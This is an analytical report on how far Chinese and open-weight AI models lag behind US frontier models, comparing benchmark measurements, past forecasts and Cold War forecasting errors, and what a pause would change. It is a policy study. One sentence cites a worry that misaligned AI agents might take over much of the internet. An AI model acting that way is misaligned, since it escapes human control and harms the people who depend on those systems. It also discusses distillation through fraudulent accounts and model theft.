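A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Fitting the abilities and difficulties to all the known results puts models on one scale, even if they took different tests. Epoch's version also accounts for some tests separating strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do.

The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0. The first American model to score above 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro, so it was 5.0 months behind.

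This figure slightly understates Moonshot's lag, since Gemini 3 Pro was better than Kimi K2.6. Counting from GPT-5 instead gives 8.4 months, which overstates the lag because GPT-5 was worse than Kimi K2.6. The lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. By 28 May, Epoch had still not scored any open-weight model above Kimi K2.6, so the lag had reached 6.3 months. To account for this growth, Epoch averages the lag over every day in a period.

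The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that includes the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. Epoch therefore re-estimates the index many times from random resamples of the test results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these re-estimates. By this lenient rule, open-weight models were an average of four months behind between January and May 2026. The average would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the closed model's.

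### The latest measurements

Epoch's four-month figure is slightly larger than its previous one, an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In a separate Epoch AI analysis of models released up to December 2025, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The three-month and seven-month averages cover nearly the same period, so the choice of method makes a large difference. For the seven-month figure, models count as equal only if they are within one point of each other. The three-month figure also includes American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series.

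The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own version of the index, based on nine tests in five fields. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On CAISI's scale, the best American model's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

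The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. Defenders can use that lag to fix weaknesses before attackers get equally good open-weight models. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as an American model released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks on company networks, which UK AISI gives less weight because it has fewer of them.

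The most recent measurements are no lower. In October 2026, Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, reported a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability, based on GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Source | Date | Follower | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models | Broad index | 7 months on average |
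| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | Broad index | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields | 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

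It is hard to say whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found that it had narrowed and Epoch found that it had widened a little, but these changes are no larger than the differences between the estimates that different methods produce.

### What the measurements miss

#### Tuning to the tests

Developers can improve a model's score on a well-known public test without making it much more useful. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. On public tests of mathematics and science, V4 Pro was within a few points of GPT-5.5, the best American model that CAISI tested. On two tests with non-public questions, V4 Pro scored 44% and 46%, against 78% and 79% for GPT-5.5.

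CAISI is not neutral, because its mandate includes helping to advance American leadership in AI. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek had an obvious interest in choosing flattering ones. Other evidence also suggests tuning. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the lag by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may be an error in the private tests, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models on other companies' servers, which may not run them as well.

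#### Unreleased models

The lag between companies' release dates can differ from the lag between the dates when they first had the models. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company released it to selected partners on 7 April. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after finishing them, comparing release dates understates their lag.

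Followers can also hold models back. Anthropic has said that Chinese developers seem to be starting to keep their best models closed. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max was closed, so Epoch did not count it in its measurement of open-weight models. Including it would not have changed the result, because it scored below Kimi K2.6.

#### Uneven skills

A single estimate of how far a developer lags can hide large differences between skills. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and several news organisations reported that China had caught up or nearly had. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of a lag of six to twelve months, and that this lead might have disappeared. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese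 model as powerful as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model at the time, until early 2027.

These reports relied partly on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which ranked Kimi K3 third in the world. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag on that index and on Epoch's index, using an unofficial estimate of Kimi K3's score for the latter. The table adds results from three other kinds of test.

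| Test | Kimi K3's position |
|---|---|
| Writing the visible parts of websites, judged by users | Ahead of every American model |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Epoch's index (unofficial score) | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Below an American model that was 7 months old |
| A simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

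The website result comes from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, which also reports that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. The last result comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In another of its tests, Kimi K3 never took full control of a target in 41 attempts, while the strongest American models did so in about 20.

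Kimi K3 was a strong model, but whether it had caught up depended on which tests people looked at. Its estimated score on Epoch's index was 155.5, against about 160 for Claude Fable 5, so the analysts' forecast of early 2027 had not yet failed. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the score fell exactly on the earlier trend for Chinese models.

#### The part of the lag that is still to come

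These measurements are all backward-looking: they show how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position, and nobody can measure it until the follower gets there.

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal if both sides improve steadily at the same speed, but the forward-looking lag is longer if the leader has just made a large jump. UK AISI warned in July that its figure of four to seven months did not show how soon open-weight models would match the recent jumps in hacking ability by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On scaling01's figures, Kimi K3 was about five months behind, but Chinese models would need about 11 months from the release of Mythos Preview to match it. The 11-month estimate assumes that Chinese progress continues at its recent rate and relies on an unofficial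 score for Mythos Preview.

Test scores measure how far followers lag in first demonstrating a capability, but not in deploying it, which also depends on computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Followers' lower prices partly offset this disadvantage. UK AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost about $85 with an older Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

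### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several of the best-known forecasts about China and AI are hard to score because they have no clear date or event. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China and an investor in Chinese AI companies, forecast how China and the United States would compare in four fields five years later. He expected China to match the United States in autonomous machines such as self-driving cars and to take a modest lead in internet services. He thought the main discoveries in AI had already been made and that applying them, which he considered a Chinese strength, would now matter more. But the most important development of the next five years was the general-purpose language model, which was not one of his four fields. On Epoch's index, no Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

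In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if current trends did not change. That decade has not ended, and the trends changed when the US government restricted chip exports to China in 2022. The commission was also arguing for more government spending on AI, which an alarming forecast would support.

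The researchers Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding were more sceptical of China. They argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Foreign Affairs, June 2023) that Chinese language models trailed American ones and depended heavily on foreign research, so fear of China was a poor reason not to regulate AI. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, though regulation would not obviously have helped the company. The three were right that China was not about to take the lead. But readers might also have expected the lag to stay long, and it later fell from 14 months in early 2024 to as little as four months.

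#### Forecasts with dates

Other people gave a date or an interval. Many were describing the present, for example by saying that China was two years behind. Listeners often take this to mean that China will need two more years to reach the United States' current level. To test that prediction, the table shows when a Chinese model first scored higher on Epoch's index than the best American model available when the statement was made.

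| Date | Who | Forecast or statement | What happened | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | China will have caught up by 2020 | It had not by July 2026 | At least 2.7 |
| October 2023 | Liu Qingfeng, head of the Chinese company iFlytek | His company will match GPT-4 in the first half of 2024 | A Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024 | 0.8 |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba | China is possibly two years behind | Matched by December 2024 | 0.4 or less |
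| May 2024 | Schmidt | The United States is two to three years ahead | Matched by December 2024 | 0.3 or less |
| July 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | Meta's open-weight models will become the most advanced from 2025 | They had not by May 2026 | More than 1.2 |
| March 2025 | Lee | China is about three months behind in some core technologies | Matched in July 2025 | 1.3 |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | China is perhaps three to six months behind | Matched in January 2026 | 1.3 to 2.5 |

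DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, proved Tsai and Schmidt wrong. It scored 133, compared with 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after Schmidt spoke. The longest lag Epoch has measured for China is 14 months, well below Schmidt's estimate of two to three years. In December 2024 Schmidt said that China had caught up in the previous six months, which overstated its progress.

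Liu's forecast was about his own company, and the ratio would be different for iFlytek's models alone. But he was right that a Chinese developer could match GPT-4 by then.

Zuckerberg was trying to persuade developers to build on Meta's models. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scored 133 on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's o3, released the same month, scored 147. By April 2026, Meta's best model was closed and still slightly behind OpenAI's.

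The ratio for Sacks is sensitive to small changes in the scores. The best American model when he spoke was o3, and the first Chinese model to beat it was Kimi K2.5, nearly eight months later. But DeepSeek-V3.2, from early December 2025, scored less than one point below o3. If that counts as a match, the upper end of his range was right.

The 2024 statements suggested too long a Chinese lag, and the 2025 statements suggested too short a one. Between them, in January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. US agencies likewise predicted too early a date for the Soviet missile force after they saw a Soviet missile fly. In both cases, people may have given too much weight to the latest news. But seven well-known statements are too few to establish this, and none of the speakers was making a careful forecast of Epoch's index.

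The speakers' interests do not fully explain the errors either. Lee had founded a Chinese AI company by 2025, and Sacks was arguing against strict limits on chip exports, so a small lag suited them both. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic supports strict limits, gave a larger one. In January 2025 he wrote that DeepSeek-V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, although on Epoch's index it had beaten Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only six months older. But Tsai also gave a large figure, even though it did not make Alibaba look good. He may have wanted to emphasise the harm done by export controls, or he may simply have been wrong.

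### Forecasts now standing

Some current forecasts should soon be testable. In June 2026 Andrew Strait of UK AISI said that open-weight models might be only five to seven months behind. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that UK AISI expected open-weight models could soon match Claude Mythos Preview at hacking. A lag of five to seven months from the release of Mythos Preview would end between September and November 2026.

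The blogger scaling01 extends past trends on Epoch's index to forecast that a Chinese model will match the overall ability of Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, with a likely range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The individual trends for Moonshot and for Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, both give a somewhat earlier date of late December 2026. The extended American and Chinese trends never cross on Epoch's index, but on the Artificial Analysis index Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index because the other gives heavy weight to short coding and office tasks. Until the two indexes agree better, a trend on either one is weak evidence about who will lead in 2028.

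#### The AI Futures Project

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The group later defended this gap against critics who thought the scenario underestimated China.

Its argument rests mainly on computing power. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expected these shares to last through 2027. American companies divide their chips among many competing projects. The group assumed that China would start to combine its chips in 2026 and eventually put 10% of the world's total into one national project. The largest American project would have 15–20%, or only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project, even though the United States as a whole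 would have five times as many chips as China. The group judged that this would keep China close behind, but it did not use the chip figures to calculate the lag in months.

Critics replied that China has more engineers. The group answered that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, which limits how much extra people help. In its model of future progress, a thousandfold increase in research talent makes progress only 25 times faster. It also argued that a large lead in methods is hard to keep because useful methods leak quickly between companies through published papers, conversations with AI models and staff who change jobs.

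So far the lag has been close to the forecast. Epoch's figure of four to six months is within the range or at its edge, and CAISI's figure of eight months is above it. The reasoning behind the forecast has proved less accurate. In the first half of 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all released competing models, with no sign that China had combined its chips. Some of them had far less computing power than the national project the group imagined. If computing power alone determined the lag, they should have been further behind. The leaks the group described may therefore matter more than the chips, at least for now.

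The group also thinks that enforcement of chip controls will determine the longer-term result. With weak enforcement, it expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030, as China learns to make its own chips. With strong enforcement, it expects a large lead that lasts until at least 2035. The group would prefer an agreement between the two countries to a race, so it has little to gain from exaggerating the American lead, though it does have a reputation to defend because it wrote the scenario.

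#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) claimed that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. It described the current lead as "at least several months". The longer lead depends on governments closing two routes that, in Anthropic's view, let Chinese developers keep up despite having too few chips.

One route is access to American chips, which Chinese companies obtain by smuggling or by renting computers in other countries. The other is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says that Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. If governments stopped both, the shortage of chips would start to hold Chinese developers back. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and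 2% in 2027. Anthropic expects the effect to grow over time, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and use its better models to help develop the next ones.

A lead of 12 to 24 months would be roughly two to three times the average that Epoch has measured since 2023, and the Chinese lag has been that long only for a time before May 2024. It became shorter while export controls were in force. Anthropic can point to Chinese executives who say that a shortage of chips is holding them back, and it attributes the shorter lag to loopholes in the controls. That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic does not estimate how many months each loophole took off the lag. Nobody outside the Chinese companies seems to know how much distillation has helped them, so nobody can say how far they would fall behind without it. They may also find other ways to manage with fewer chips.

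Anthropic has a commercial interest in this forecast. It competes with the Chinese developers, some of whom it accuses of copying its models, and the policies it recommends would hinder them. The forecast also supports those policies, because a small lead now makes action seem urgent and the prospect of a large one later makes it seem worthwhile.

The forecast will be hard to score. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, so the result will not be clear until then. If governments do not adopt the policies, a short lag in 2028 would not count against the forecast, because Anthropic's other scenario has China only a few months behind that year. The forecast fails only if governments close both routes and the lag still stays below a year.

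## What the record implies for estimating follower AI timelines

Several agencies and individuals often forecast the same event using the same assumptions, so counting every forecast would overweight the most discussed cases. The table therefore has one row per capability, which gives the first official US forecast that yields an error ratio and, for five capabilities, the ratio of a later forecast.

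| Capability | Type of event | First forecast | Error ratio | Later forecast | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | First demonstration | October 1946 | 0.55 | July 1949 | 0.04 |
| Soviet satellite | First demonstration | December 1955 | 0.9 | March 1957 | 0.7 |
| Chinese hydrogen bomb | First demonstration | April 1962 | 0.67 or less | | |
| Chinese atomic bomb | First demonstration | August 1964 | 0.4 or less | | |
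| North Korean ICBM | First demonstration | September 1999 | 1.2 | January 2017 | 0.16 |
| First ten Soviet ICBMs | Deployment | October 1954 | 1.1 | December 1957 | 3.4 |
| 500 Soviet ICBMs | Deployment | December 1957 | 2.6 | | |
| New Soviet ICBMs in the 1960s | Deployment | 1962–72 (average) | 0.33 | | |
| Chinese ICBMs | Deployment | October 1964 | 1.6 | July 1968 | 2.9 |
| Chinese medium-range missiles | Deployment | February 1965 | 0.6 | | |

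Six of the ten first forecasts overestimated how long rivals would take, and four underestimated it. Four of the five first demonstrations came earlier than forecast, but only two of the five deployments did.

The table's selection of forecasts exaggerates how much they overestimated the time rivals would need. For the two Chinese bombs, the agencies gave only a date before which they did not expect a test, which yields a ratio only if the rival beats that date. Their 1995 forecast that North Korea would not have a missile able to reach most of the United States within 15 years was of the same kind, but it isn't in the table because it came true. Germany and Japan are missing because they never reached the capability people feared. The Soviet hydrogen bomb is missing because its ratio depends on which test counts.

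Of the five later forecasts, three missed by more calendar time than the earlier forecast of the same event, and two missed by about the same amount. Analysts had more information by then, but they had also become attached to an assumption about ore or overreacted to a successful or failed test.

### Applying the ratios to a 12-month forecast

Suppose analysts forecast that a follower will need 12 months to match a leading AI developer that has paused. Multiplying 12 months by each error ratio shows how long the follower would take if the analysts were as wrong as past forecasters. This calculation is new to this report, and the sample of past forecasts is small and not random.

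| Ratios used | Number | Shortest | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first forecasts | 10 | 4 months | 9 months | 31 months |
| Without the Soviet atomic bomb | 9 | 4 months | 11 months | 31 months |
| First demonstrations only | 5 | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Deployments only | 5 | 4 months | 13 months | 31 months |

The median stays fairly close to 12 months, but the range is very wide. Removing the Soviet atomic bomb, the best-known forecasting failure, moves the median from nine months to eleven. The first demonstrations are the closest comparison, because matching a paused developer's best model would be a first demonstration. But if the Soviet test of August 1953 counts as a hydrogen bomb, it adds a ratio of 0.17 and lowers the bottom of the range for first demonstrations to two months.

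The follower would have matched the leader before the end of a six-month pause in two of the ten cases, a nine-month pause in five and a 12-month pause in six. A leader relying on a 12-month forecast should therefore not plan a 12-month pause, although these counts are not probabilities.

Most of the historical forecasts looked years ahead, and their errors may not shrink in proportion when a forecast covers only 12 months. The seven dated statements about AI in the previous section covered shorter periods, so they provide a partial check. Their ratios ran from 0.3 or less to at least 2.7. Applied to a 12-month forecast, those ratios give a range from under four months to over 32 months, which is almost the same as the range from the historical forecasts.

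### Three ways to read the record

#### Shorten every estimate

Some planners might shorten every estimate because leaders underrate followers. Four of the five first demonstrations support them by coming earlier than forecast, whereas most rivals would have arrived after a careful forecast of the most likely date. The Soviet Union under Stalin and North Korea under Kim Jong Un both beat the forecasts by making catching up a national priority, and Chinese AI developers are also clearly trying to catch up. A leader might lose some months of safety work if it expects the follower too soon, but it could lose its lead if it expects the follower too late.

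However, the four cases are weaker evidence for shortening estimates than they seem. The agencies correctly forecast the date by which the satellite would go up, and it went up three months before then. The two Chinese bombs are in the table only because the forecasts for them failed. Without these three cases, one first demonstration came early and one came late. Shortening every estimate would also have made the missile-gap forecasts even worse. Qian argues that Americans already overrate China because they mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. A forecaster who knows about the Soviet bomb may also have already shortened the estimate because of it.

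#### Widen the range

Another option is to keep the central date and widen the range around it. US forecasts underestimated how fast the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, overestimated how fast it would build its first missile force, and underestimated its pace again in the 1960s. Officials correcting their last mistake helped cause the next one. Well-known statements from 2024 underestimated how fast Chinese AI would advance, and those from 2025 overestimated it. Nobody at the time could have known which way to adjust, but they all could have been less certain, as could nearly all the officials in Friedman's survey.

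A range as wide as 4 to 31 months should still affect how long a leader pauses, even though people who favour a pause can quote the upper end and people who oppose one can quote the lower end. If analysts are sure that the follower needs 10 to 14 months, a nine-month pause looks safe. If they keep the central estimate of 12 months but allow for errors as large as the historical ones, there is a serious chance that the follower will catch up before the pause ends, so the leader should plan a shorter one.

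#### Set the record aside

The historical record may be irrelevant to AI. It consists mostly of government guesses about secret weapons programmes that needed mines, reactors and test sites. AI developers, by contrast, sell their products to the public, and outsiders can test them within weeks. Dozens of measurements of the actual lag between American and Chinese models should be better evidence than ten ratios from the Cold War and North Korea.

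This is a good argument for basing the central estimate on measured lags. But measured lags describe the past, and as scaling01 points out, the future lag is a forecast that depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research. A pause would make past trends a worse guide, because all the measurements come from a period when the leader was still advancing. Many of the historical errors also came from how analysts reasoned, which is no different when they study chips instead of uranium.

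The evidence best supports centring the forecast range on measured lags and widening it. It more weakly supports also moving the centre a little earlier when the follower is clearly making an all-out effort.

### Whether the old causes of error apply to AI

#### The leader's history as a timetable

Some analysts assumed that a rival would take as long as the leader had. Their forecasts were fairly accurate for the first Soviet atomic bomb but poor for China's hydrogen bomb and North Korea's missile. AI forecasters make a similar assumption when they convert the American advantage in computing power into months, based on how quickly models have improved as developers used more computing power.

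The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, made such a calculation, which ChinaTalk describes. IFP estimated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the top Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The measured lag is about half that, and IFP attributes the difference, about 6.5 months, to distillation. It had little evidence for this estimate, mainly experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. As with the Chinese hydrogen bomb, a forecast based only on the leader's experience would have overestimated how long the follower needed.

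#### A supposed bottleneck

Chips now have the role in AI forecasts that uranium ore had in 1940s forecasts of the Soviet bomb. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) argued that Chinese chips were improving on many measures but still faced major bottlenecks. That may well be right, but US analysts misjudged the size of the Soviet ore shortage even though the shortage was real.

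The supply of chips is uncertain too, partly because of smuggling. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, reports IFP's projections of how much computing power the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the US government allowed sales of better chips.

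If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a lead of 13 months, as IFP's other figures suggest, each of the four doublings adds a little over three months. An analyst who underestimated China's computing power by half would put China about three months too far behind. If the American advantage fell from tenfold to twofold, the lead would shrink by more than seven months. Mistakes about the supply of chips are therefore likely to matter less than large changes in export policy, provided each doubling adds about the same amount of time.

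A follower can also find ways to manage with fewer resources. China made 7-nanometre chips without the machines many people thought it needed. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) cites reports that Chinese companies have made an important part of their models cheaper to run. ChinaTalk and Alexander doubt that Chinese developers are more efficient overall. ChinaTalk argues that companies with more chips can run more experiments, and that useful discoveries spread in both directions. If so, Chinese efficiency explains little of the present lag, though a discovery that stayed secret could still make a forecast wrong.

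#### Secrecy

Secrecy is much less of a problem than it was in 1949. The CIA's analysts had to infer Soviet progress from evidence such as calcium orders, and could confirm a bomb only after it exploded. Researchers can now measure the AI lag every few months. If a follower is moving faster than forecast, they can revise the forecast before the follower catches up.

They still can't see unreleased models, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured American lead. A pause would give Chinese developers another reason to hide their best models, because the leader might restart once it saw how close they were.

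#### Theft and copying

Forecasters of the Soviet bomb mostly ignored spying, whereas AI forecasters know that copying happens but can't say exactly how much it helps. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that distillation was far from the only factor in their progress.

The amount of copying could also change quickly. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that new safeguards had cut distillers' data collection by 90–99%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and a grey market resells access to its models in China. The safeguards hide a model's reasoning, but customers can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Chinese developers can learn from these, and they seem to have copied most in coding.

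Stealing a complete model would help a follower much more than distillation. Even with Klaus Fuchs's information, the Soviets had to mine ore and build a reactor, whereas someone who stole a trained AI model's files would need only enough computing power to run it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy models or research secrets, and says that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a government. A forecast should give the chance of such a theft separately, because averaging it into the follower's normal progress would hide the possibility of a sudden jump.

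#### Knowing that something can be done

The Soviets knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Gwern argues in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that the first country to demonstrate artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would likewise set off a race. Other countries would know that it was possible and could borrow, steal or imitate the methods. Gwern assumes the leader would have a year, or two at most, before China followed, but doesn't show how to derive that figure.

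This advantage should cause smaller forecasting errors for AI than it did for the atomic bomb. Chinese developers have benefited each time American companies showed that a new capability was possible, so the measured lag already includes the effect. The advantage matters more for a capability that nobody has yet demonstrated, because if a leader paused before demonstrating it, followers would have to find out for themselves whether it could work.

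#### Interested forecasters

Many people who estimate China's progress want something from the US government. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said China was "right behind us", according to Blablová and Rahman. Alexander accuses Nvidia of lobbying for permission to sell more chips to China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser, as saying the United States was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts", which supports his opposition to slowing down. Those who favour slowing down also have a stake. 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk both argue that China depends heavily on American work, which makes a slowdown look safer.

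Anyone can now check a claim about the AI lag against public test results, while nobody outside the government could check the Air Force's missile figures in 1960. But the tests don't directly measure how the lag would change if the leader slowed, so a forecaster's interests can more easily influence that part of the estimate.

### What a pause changes

It is easier to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because the target no longer moves. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (April 2025) predicted that China would likely match American models that year, which allowed eight months. A Chinese model passed the best American model of April 2025 after nine months, an error ratio of 1.1. But Chinese developers had still not caught up with the newest American models by July 2026, so the error ratio against those models is at least 1.8. The forecast would have been nearly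 right if American companies had stopped in April 2025 and Chinese progress had been the same.

Chinese developers would probably have progressed more slowly without American companies to follow. ChinaTalk calls the help they get from following closely "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Besides distillation, they can use methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven.

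These figures give rough limits for how long China would need to catch up if American companies stopped completely. At its present rate of progress, it would match them in six to seven months. If it immediately lost all their help and its own resources kept growing as before, it would need up to 13 or 14 months. The actual time is probably in between, because the existing American models would still be available to copy. The loss would matter most after Chinese developers caught up, because they would have nothing left to imitate. They might therefore match a paused leader fairly quickly but take a long time to get far ahead of it.

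Delaying releases can make the gap look smaller without shrinking it. ChinaTalk considers a case in which drafting is worth six months and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months while continuing their research. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap may not shrink at all. But outsiders can test only the released models, so an analyst who relied on public scores might wrongly conclude that China was catching up.

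A leader that paused too long might be able to recover. Parrack estimates that the leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and that this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. If the Chinese developer got three months ahead during a pause, the American developer would make 1.9 months of Chinese progress each month after restarting, and would close the gap in a little over three months. Catching up would take longer if the Chinese developer's better models also sped up its research, and the American developer might never catch up if that effect were strong enough.

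The follower might also change how hard it tries. In York's reconstruction of a US delay on the hydrogen bomb, the American lead survived only if the Soviets slowed down too. Chinese leaders might treat an American pause as a reason to relax, or as their best chance to get ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) warns that if the Americans do not slow down, China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed that the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage. Forecasters cannot predict any of these reactions from test scores.

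### What Amodei and Alexander assume about the lead

Amodei writes that pacing does not mean halting model training, and that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He limits any slowdown to the American lead over China, but does not give a number for that lead in that passage. His company's paper on 2028 describes it only as "at least several months".

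A delay of a year or two is hard to reconcile with a lead of about seven months. If a leader seven months ahead halves its speed and the follower keeps its pace, the follower catches up after 14 months. If the leader slows to three-quarters speed, it takes 28 months. In both cases, the leader has lost seven months of progress by the time the follower catches up. A delay of one to two years therefore requires a lead of the same length, or a follower that also slows down.

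To get both, Amodei wants to seek an agreement with China and to have stricter controls on chips and better protection against theft, which he believes could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Kumari reports this belief but doesn't give a calculation to support it. Amodei also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Even if he is right about the controls, most of their benefit might come after that.

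Bauschard thinks Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei doesn't explain which capabilities China would lead in or how a better model would result in military domination. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the calculation of how long a slowdown can last.

Alexander's November 2025 post assumes a longer lead. He thought the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. He also wrote that China expected to need ten years to catch up in making chips. He doesn't show how he converted computing power into years, and he says in a footnote that this part of the post came mostly from personal conversations, though two other writers had reached similar conclusions. At the rate implied by IFP's figures, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months before allowing for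 copying. Alexander thought China would lag by one to two years even with smuggled chips and stolen technology. That is roughly two to three times the lag Epoch had measured, so his estimate, like those of 1948, gave the follower too much time.

But he was writing about safety rules, not a pause, and his main conclusion hardly depends on the length of the lead. He estimated that the rules under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8 times. At IFP's rate, that would shorten the US lead by about three days. Even if the rules added 10%, the loss would be around two weeks. A one-year halt would take a hundred times as much time from the lead as the rules he considered. His post is therefore good evidence that the United States could adopt modest regulation without losing much of its lead, but very weak evidence that it could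 pause for long without doing so.

### Forecasting practices that the cases support

A catch-up forecast should name the event it predicts precisely enough that people who disagree about China could agree on whether it had happened. One example is the first Chinese model to score at least as high on Epoch's index as the best American model at the start of the pause. "China catches up" is too vague, as the dispute over the Soviet hydrogen bomb showed. The forecast should give a separate date for deployment, because a country can build a matching model long before it has the computing power to run that model across its economy.

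Forecasters should give odds for several dates. With no other evidence, a forecaster whose central estimate is 12 months could use the ten historical ratios as a rough guide and estimate a 20% chance that the follower matches the leader within six months, 50% within nine and 90% within 19. Good measurements of the follower's recent progress would justify a narrower range. Forecasters should also give separate dates for a follower that continues at its present level of effort and one that makes catching up a national priority, because misjudging effort led to errors in forecasts about Germany, the Soviet Union and North Korea.

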